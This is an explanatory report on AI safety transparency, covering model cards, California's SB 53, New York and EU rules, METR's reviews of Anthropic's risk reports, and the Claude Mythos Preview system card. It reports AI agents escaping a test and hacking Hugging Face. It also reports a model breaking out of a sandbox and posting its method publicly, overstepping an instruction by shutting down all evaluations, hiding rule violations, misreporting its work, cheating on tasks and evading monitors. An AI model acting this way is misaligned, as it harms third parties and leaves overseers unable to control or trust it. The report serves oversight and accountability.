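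Google's record undercut this explanation. Gemini 2.0 Flash was already generally available and had no card either. Google's most recent card, for Gemini 1.5 Pro, was more than a year old. The blogger thezvi also pointed out in *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA* that Gemini 2.5 was called "experimental" but was already widely released.

Critics told Fortune (2025) that Google had broken promises it made at the White House in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. In the White House pledge, companies agreed to publish reports on significant new public releases of models more powerful than the leading ones at the time. The pledge did not exempt experimental releases. Google called the accusation "inaccurate".

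Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after launching the model, which it was by then calling a preview. In the card, Google promised a detailed technical report after general availability and separate reports on dangerous capabilities, one of them "coming soon". Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, told Fortune that the card's safety information was "meager".

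Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro generally available on 17 June and published the technical report. In it, Google disclosed that a version of the model had set off the company's early warning for help with cyberattacks, although it hadn't reached the capability threshold. Safety reports are meant to tell the public about findings like this, but by then the public had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro for twelve weeks.

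### Grok 4 with no card and no label

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and presented it as one of the most intelligent models in the world, with no suggestion that it was experimental. The timing was poor. Earlier that week Grok had posted racist and pro-Nazi messages on the social network X. Willison (2025) wrote the next day that xAI would have to do much better if it wanted developers to build on Grok, and noted that Grok 4 had no model card. Within days xAI published a postmortem blaming the messages on instructions in Grok's prompts, but a week after launch Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that there was still no card.

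Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, argued that xAI had behaved worse than Google and OpenAI. Marks wrote that those companies had at least tested their models before release and documented what they found, but "xAI does not". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it was "false" to say the company had done no tests of dangerous capabilities. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*, which reported the exchange, concluded that outsiders couldn't tell who was right. Both statements could be partly true, since a company can run tests without publishing the results.

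xAI published a card on 20 August, six weeks after the launch, together with a new safety framework. The framework included numerical limits, which many companies avoid, but they were weak ones. For the risk of losing control of a model, xAI relied on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure, and accepted any dishonesty rate below one in two. A model could lie in 49% of the test's cases and pass. For dangerous requests, the framework allowed fewer than one answer in twenty. The critique *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* called these limits nearly meaningless and noted that xAI hadn't said whether it met the one for dangerous requests.

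### Why the label mattered

A voluntary promise applies only to the kinds of models it names, and in 2025 developers chose how to label their own models. "Frontier" is a relative term, so a company with a stronger model nearly ready can say that almost anything else it sells is behind the frontier. "Experimental" and "preview" describe the developer's plans for a model and indicate little about how many people can use it or what they can do with it. A preview gives someone who wants help with a cyberattack the same answers as a finished product with the same parameters and safeguards.

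It is reasonable to delay a long report on a preview, because companies change previews often and the report may be out of date within a month. They should still publish a short card at launch and a longer one later. Google published a short card while Gemini 2.5 Pro was still a preview, so it could probably have published one three weeks earlier, at launch.

### What California requires by release day

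California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, classifies models by the amount of computation used to train them rather than by the company's label. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations. By a common rule of thumb, training on each token of text takes about six operations per parameter in use. A model that used a trillion parameters and trained on 17 trillion tokens would just exceed the threshold, because 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 is about 1.02 × 10^26.

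Anyone who trains such a model must publish a basic report by the time they release it, with the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. Companies that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Their reports must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and what else they did to comply with the framework. A system card that includes all this information counts as the report.

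"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. Jailbreak scores like GPT-4.1's would belong in the report only if the company used them to assess such a risk, and sycophancy scores would almost never belong.

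Under SB 53, a company releases a model when it makes the model available to outsiders for use, so calling it a "preview" no longer determines whether it has been released. The law makes an exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. That exception sounds a little like Google's explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it would be hard to apply to a chatbot open to the general public.

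A substantially modified model needs a new report, but each large developer decides what counts as substantial and explains in its own framework how it does so. The report published at release also doesn't have to state how much computing power went into training. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 operations, so today it would almost certainly need a report at launch. For GPT-4.1, outsiders would have to take OpenAI's word that the model was below the threshold. The legislature seems to have foreseen this difficulty, because it requires state officials to consider whether outsiders can verify a definition when they recommend changes to it. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

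Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal deployment, normally every three months. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. These documents are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report on incidents, without company names. An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal-deployment assessments public and set the maximum penalty at $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The final maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

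SB 53 lets companies redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

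*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. It said California still had to strengthen its ability to evaluate models.

### How New York and the European Union differ

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses California's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* found that the two states have identical requirements for frameworks and release-day reports. Their rules on redaction are also the same.

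New York is stricter about what happens afterwards. Under the bill text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that it happened. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, name their main owners and pay the office's costs. The office can also add publication requirements without a new law. This power may matter more than the fines, because the office could eventually require details that current reports omit. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk remain confidential. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law.

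The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must show that it meets the Act by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

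Under that chapter, a company gives the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time the model goes on sale in Europe. A company acting in good faith can send an interim report and take up to 15 more working days for the full one. Companies also report serious incidents to the AI Office, within two to fifteen days depending on the harm. They promise to publish a summary of the model report only to the extent needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove anything that would weaken safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. Separately, the Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data, whatever the model's risk.

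The regulator in Brussels can therefore learn more about a model than readers in California can, though European users may learn less from the code than Californians do from SB 53. European fines are also much larger, at up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $20 billion in sales could be fined up to $600 million. The Commission gained the power to impose these fines only on 2 August 2026, and models already on the European market a year earlier, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

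None of these laws requires a company to wait for government approval, so the US government's role in the GPT-5.6 release had a different basis.

### Accusations and a lawsuit in 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Within six weeks, a watchdog group made the first public accusation that a company had broken the law, over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident" it had complied.

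*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a more specific complaint, made in September by the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI had said it would assess each new model and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and none of their system cards included the tiers. OpenAI replied that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices matched the law.

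That reply is plausible for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which the Preparedness Framework covers. It is less plausible for loss of control, which the Midas Project says that older framework doesn't assess. If OpenAI did assess the models for loss of control under the newer document, SB 53 required it to summarise the results by release day. If it didn't, it may have failed to follow its own framework, which the law also penalises. OpenAI might answer that some of its other tests amount to the same assessment, and only a court could decide whether they do. The fines for three violations would total at most $3 million.

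California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a different matter. In July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face found that they had reached five customer datasets. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 hadn't covered the attack. The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps to explain why. Most kinds require death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the remaining kind requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

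Bonta relied instead on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. His office accused OpenAI of misleading the public and of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had told the public about only 27. The state wants court orders, repayment of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the competition law. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singled out the company over a problem every major AI developer had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports on it (Boone, *California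 sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

A safety report published on release day wouldn't have settled that dispute, because the incidents happened during testing. But the case suggests that a company's public statements about safety can create legal risk even where SB 53 doesn't apply.

### Scoring companies on what they publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, covers a much wider range of disclosures than these laws require. The edition published in December 2025 scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. A company earns one point for each kind of information it discloses, from training data and computing power to test results, usage and effects on society. Some companies submitted the information themselves, and the researchers gathered it for the rest.

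IBM came first with 95 points, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18. xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Tougher indicators and newly added companies explain some of the decline, but Meta and Mistral each lost about half their points or more, which changes in method alone don't easily explain.

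All the indicators count equally, so a point for describing energy use is worth as much as a point for the results of a dangerous-capability test. IBM's lead is therefore weak evidence that its models are safer than Anthropic's, or even that its safety tests are better. A company could also get every available point for fully disclosing a bad decision. And because the index is a snapshot, a card published six weeks late can earn the same credit as one published on launch day. Late publication was the main complaint about Grok 4.

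### OpenAI's running test results

OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub on 14 May 2025, the day GPT-4.1 came to ChatGPT. The web page compared the scores of the company's models on tests of harmful content, jailbreaks, hallucination and whether a model follows its developer's instructions over a user's when the two conflict. VentureBeat reported that GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 on the test of conflicting instructions. OpenAI said it would update the page periodically, whereas a system card mainly describes a model at launch.

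The hub let readers check whether a new model did worse than an old one on the same test without searching through several long documents. They could also find scores for a model with no card of its own. If OpenAI reran the tests after an update, the hub could show a decline that a launch-day card would not include.

But OpenAI chose the hub's tests and ran them itself. The hub opened about two weeks after the company withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, yet it had no score for sycophancy. It also didn't include results on dangerous capabilities or the reasons for releasing a model, which OpenAI left to the system cards. The hub couldn't replace a system card for GPT-4.1, and on its own it wouldn't satisfy SB 53 today.

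## An outside review: METR and Anthropic's risk reports

California requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, but the developers make those assessments themselves. An outside reviewer can check a company's reasoning and may see evidence that the company won't publish. Some of the most detailed public reviews come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models and has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports.

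In a risk report, unlike in a system card, the company mainly argues how much risk its models pose and why it accepts that risk, so a reviewer can look for weak steps in the argument. Anthropic tried the format in 2025 with a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) followed that October, and the two organisations repeated the exercise in 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6.

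### The argument about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's February 2026 report concerned sabotage, defined as "autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". The worry is that the model might do harm of its own accord. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic began by naming eight routes from sabotage to catastrophe. The model might deliberately do poor work across safety research in general, or sabotage particular safety projects. It might plant hidden weaknesses in code to help later models, or corrupt their training data. It might copy itself out of the company and operate alone, or keep running inside the company without permission. It might also sabotage research at other AI developers or distort decisions in major governments.

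For each route, Anthropic listed the obstacles the model would face and estimated how strong they were. It also made four general claims that, if true, would mean the risk was lower on every route. METR judged the reasoning behind each claim separately from whether the claim was true.

| Anthropic's claim | Quality of the reasoning, according to METR | Whether METR agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained in the current way are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own | Significant issues | Mostly |
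| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Limits on the model's abilities, together with security and monitoring, make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Yes |

METR accepted that the alignment assessment had found nothing, but wasn't sure it would have found dangerous goals if they existed. The result is reassuring only if the assessment had a good chance of detecting such goals.

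### What Anthropic showed the reviewers

The review started on 11 February, when Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted report. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel and in comments on the document. METR asked for more information on over two dozen points, some of which led to several exchanges. Anthropic also provided a draft of its own internal review. METR had already measured Opus 4.6's performance on software tasks, but in this review it mostly checked evidence that Anthropic had gathered.

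Some of the private answers settled an objection or made it less serious. METR had objected that Anthropic said too little about whether its training tasks rewarded power-seeking. Anthropic then shared more results from its automated scans of the tasks. One scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but people had checked those and thought they looked no more worrying than the rest. METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor.

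Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at finishing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, when told to do so. In another answer, it told METR privately that the experiment behind this finding had methodological problems and had probably overstated the ability. METR became slightly less worried about the ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the report's other experiments.

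Anthropic removed five passages from the public version, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR found the reasons broadly fair, though it thought some information from one passage could have been published with little downside. The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions, which is useful to know because readers can't judge its importance themselves. However, METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have published other information that it had shared with METR only in correspondence.

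### The verdict

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". None of its objections was serious enough to overturn that conclusion, but it thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It agreed that five of the eight routes contributed little risk and mostly agreed about the other three: general underperformance on safety research, corrupted training data and distorted government decisions. The argument that those three contributed little risk relied more heavily on the alignment assessment.

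METR's main doubt about the assessment concerned evaluation awareness. Much of the evidence came from artificial scenarios, which METR expected models could recognise as artificial. Anthropic hadn't investigated in depth how often this happened or how it changed the model's behaviour.

METR also knew of bad behaviour outside the assessment. Opus 4.6 had acted deceptively in a simulated vending business, although it sometimes indicated that it thought it was in a game. Opus 4.6 also cheated in 19 runs in METR's measurements on software tasks, compared with five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. METR warned that it had used different infrastructure and checks for the two models, so the comparison is rough. None of this amounts to sabotage, but the assessment had missed some of these minor faults, so METR suspected that the assessment had missed others too.

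METR's other major objection was to the evidence about what the model could do. Anthropic argued partly that Opus 4.6 lacked the ability to carry out ambitious harm. That argument depends on showing an upper limit to the model's abilities, and Anthropic's main evidence for one was a survey of 16 employees. METR wanted Anthropic to specify which abilities sabotage would require, in a form that tests could prove wrong. It also recommended more rigorous tests of dangerous abilities, a study of evaluation awareness and wider monitoring of the model's use inside Anthropic.

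Anthropic revised its report after seeing a draft of the review, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions on 12 March. Publishing both was a good choice, because anyone who read only the second review would have underestimated how many problems the reviewers had found.

### How weeks of public use affected the verdict

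METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations". METR sensibly counted this use as evidence, since many people had given the model far more varied work than any test could.

But nobody has this evidence when deciding whether to release a model, because it comes only after release. METR's reviewers were therefore more confident in the end than they would have been the day before launch. A new model has no such record, and an older model's record helps only if the two are similar. METR thought that even Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 differed too much in training and scale for the older model's behaviour to offer strong reassurance about the newer one.

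The more likely public use is to expose a dangerous fault, the more reassuring it is when nothing happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer thinks there is a 4% chance that a model has a dangerous fault, and that a few weeks of public use would expose such a fault half the time. If nothing happens in those weeks, the chance falls to (0.04 × 0.5) / (0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96), or about 2%. If public use would expose the fault only one time in ten, it falls only to about 3.6%.

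The second case probably fits several of Anthropic's eight routes better. Corrupted training data, for example, would do its damage inside an AI company, and perhaps not until a later model. Customers who use the current model for programming or writing would be unlikely to notice.

### The survey of 16 employees

The same survey mattered even more in the *Anthropic Risk Report: February 2026*, which has a section on the danger of AI automating research and development. AI that did research without people might speed up dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's case that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low.

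Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, so it couldn't fully automate AI research. It treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, and concluded that the risk was low in all of them. Most of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability had become too easy to show the model's limits, so the company relied mainly on asking 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met this threshold.

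Five of the 16 had originally said otherwise. Three thought such a replacement was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question as intended, so it objected that "none of the participants" was inaccurate. It also pointed out that following up only the worrying answers could bias the result. METR had no reason to think anyone had strongly pressured the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

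The answer options were also too coarse. The most reassuring was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who chose it might have meant 1% or 49%. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1% or letting people write in a percentage. METR also said that asking about abilities that "we don't expect to see" may have nudged people towards that answer.

Sixteen answers would be weak evidence even if every one had been clear. If the 16 were a random sample of staff and none thought the model could do the job, up to about 17% of all staff could still have thought it could, at the usual 95% confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/16)). Staff could also be mistaken. After its earlier experiments on programmers' productivity, METR was sceptical that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

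METR also thought Anthropic was asking about the wrong threshold, because research could speed up enormously without being fully automated. For example, AI could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but concluded that the evidence in the report was "inadequate to establish this". If it had relied on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. Further information that Anthropic had shared privately partly persuaded it, but it also needed evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests and, again, public use. By then people had used Opus 4.6 for months, with no credible reports that it had substantially automated research in a dangerous field.

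This section of the report contained no redactions for METR to review, and Anthropic made none in METR's text. But Anthropic relied heavily on material it hadn't published, including internal research tests, its monitoring of how fast its models were improving, and the survey. METR saw some of this material and found Anthropic's summaries of the survey and the monitoring generally consistent with it. METR didn't judge whether Anthropic was right to keep the material private. The number of redactions is therefore a poor guide to how much the public can check, because readers can see where a sentence has been blacked out but may never learn about a document the company didn't mention.

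The review took two months. METR (2026) published two versions on 8 May, the original and one that allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make, and recommended that readers use the original. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work on this basis. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic said that it can't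 publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. The evaluators are supposed to examine the private information and tell the public what they conclude.

Embedded evaluators can also start earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests couldn't have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in saying so, since it was working towards becoming an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is right. Embedded evaluators can also speak directly to employees, which in the spring might have let METR ask the five survey respondents what they meant.

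METR had already tried a closer form of review. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they were very uncertain and wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that even these reviewers didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

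The public can check very little of this. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table describing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way.

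The same access allowed METR to compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for disclosing many alarming details it could have withheld. But the private version was less definite on at least one important point. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators.

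The public sentence may well have been true, but it sounded more certain than the private one, and only someone with both versions could have noticed the difference. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. It also thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

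### What makes a review independent

A reviewer needs both access to find problems and freedom to publish them. In the spring of 2026, METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic require redactions, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic could also veto a review altogether. It never used that power, and the only change it obtained to the sabotage review was a vaguer description of how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's. Still, when a company can block a review, readers can't be sure that it would have allowed a harsher one. METR said it wanted later agreements to allow redactions only.

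*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that by October, METR could publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions. METR had gained a stronger right to publish, but its autumn assessment showed readers less of the decisive evidence than its sabotage review had. The subject partly explains this, because details of how a company speeds up its research are valuable to competitors, while an argument about sabotage mostly isn't.

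The terms were hard to negotiate. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. Proposals included having company staff observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The fear is reasonable, but employees may tell an evaluator less when a colleague is watching. OpenAI defended cuts to reports as protecting confidential information, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026).

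Payment can also weaken a reviewer's independence. METR took no money from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, though it received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic has also chosen as an embedded evaluator, has a commercial arrangement with the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's standard is that an evaluator should neither own shares in the company it evaluates nor depend on it financially. Accenture has many other customers, so the fees needn't make it dependent on Anthropic, but they do give it a reason to keep Anthropic happy. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic thought pooled or government funding would be better.

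Personal ties are harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it is not, because many of METR's staff would fail the independence rules for accountants, METR has too few people, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. The objection about authority is the strongest, since METR can criticise a release but nothing in these arrangements lets it stop one, and the company still chooses its own reviewers. The charge that METR can't judge independently is harder to reconcile with its reviews. METR told the public that a published conclusion about catastrophic risk lacked adequate evidence, which a reviewer protecting its friends would be unlikely to do.

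A reviewer also needs enough time before the decision. METR sent Anthropic its draft on sabotage after two weeks and its draft on automated research after more than five weeks, but both times the model was already public. METR sometimes tests models earlier, and in September it published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 before release. Signatories of the White House Accord have promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but that promise alone doesn't settle when the work must happen.

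### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators who rely on interviews need employees who feel free to answer. That became a public issue in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Early that month, OpenAI told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

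The researchers gave a different account in an open letter and posts on X. Korbak reported being told that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job and that OpenAI had given no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI didn't say publicly what information the researchers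 had mishandled.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and which rules applied. Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator. Whatever the facts, other employees now have a reason to be careful. The three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who isn't sure what an evaluator is allowed to hear will probably say less, and the evaluator may never know what was left out. Clear written rules about what staff may tell evaluators would protect both the company's secrets and its employees.

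The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of Sam Altman's 12 September pledge to match Anthropic in giving evaluators the access of an employee. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

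## Claude Mythos Preview: a safety report for a model held back from the public

In late February 2026, while METR was reviewing Anthropic's case about Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's staff started using a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would give the model to selected organisations for defensive security work but wouldn't offer it to the public. It still published a full system card. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that the card was 244 pages long and that Anthropic had never before published one without making the model commercially available.

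In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi compared Anthropic's decision to hold the model back with OpenAI's decision about GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI had acted on a general fear of what people might do with its model, whereas Anthropic had found specific attacks that worked.

### A day of tests before staff could use it

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a decision process that began with use inside the company. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable. Anthropic had usually let staff use a new version once test results during training looked acceptable, even in programming tools that let the model act on company systems. This time it kept the first usable version out of those tools for 24 hours and gave it only to a small test group, because a misaligned model might damage those systems.

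Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of real staff requests to coding agents and checked whether the model was hiding dangerous abilities. They also tried to get it to steal its own parameters or the company's most important cryptographic keys, but it refused, even under pressure. They found no coherent harmful goals. But the model was better than its predecessor at finishing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes reported steps it hadn't carried out. The team recommended going ahead, research leaders reviewed the recommendation, and staff got access on 24 February.

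The worst behaviour appeared only after that. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a closed-off computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It succeeded, and the researcher received an unexpected email. The computer was separate from the systems that held the model's parameters. Without being asked, the model then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. In another incident, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation and specifically warned it to be careful, but it shut down all similar evaluations for every user. In a few cases, early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it.

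Anthropic admitted that it hadn't known how much risk these versions posed when it first let staff use them. It later found that it hadn't tested the model enough in long working sessions, the setting that had worried it most. The automated tester struggled to simulate such sessions convincingly, and a small test group couldn't match the variety of real work. Rare behaviour is also hard to catch in a day, and Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code sessions.

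The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concluded that tests before deployment are still necessary but can't be the main means of control. It recommended that companies rely more on staged access, live monitoring and procedures for handling incidents. That fits this case, since monitoring found what the review had missed. But monitoring finds harm after it has begun, so it works best for damage a company can undo. Anthropic plans to repeat the 24-hour review for future models, with practice runs on earlier versions and more tests inside the tools staff use.

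### How a better-behaved model can be riskier

Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by a significant margin, but also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any model the company had released. To explain how both could be true, Anthropic compared the model to an experienced mountaineering guide. The guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire experienced guides for harder climbs in more remote places, where mistakes are more dangerous. Similarly, people give a more capable model harder work and more access, and watch it less closely.

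For example, suppose an old model acts recklessly in 10 of every million tasks and causes $1,000 of damage each time. A new model does so in 4 of every million, but causes $5,000 of damage each time. Failures have fallen by 60%, but the expected damage per million tasks has doubled from $10,000 to $20,000. If people also give the new model more tasks, the total rises further. A system card that reported only how often a model misbehaved would make the new model look safer.

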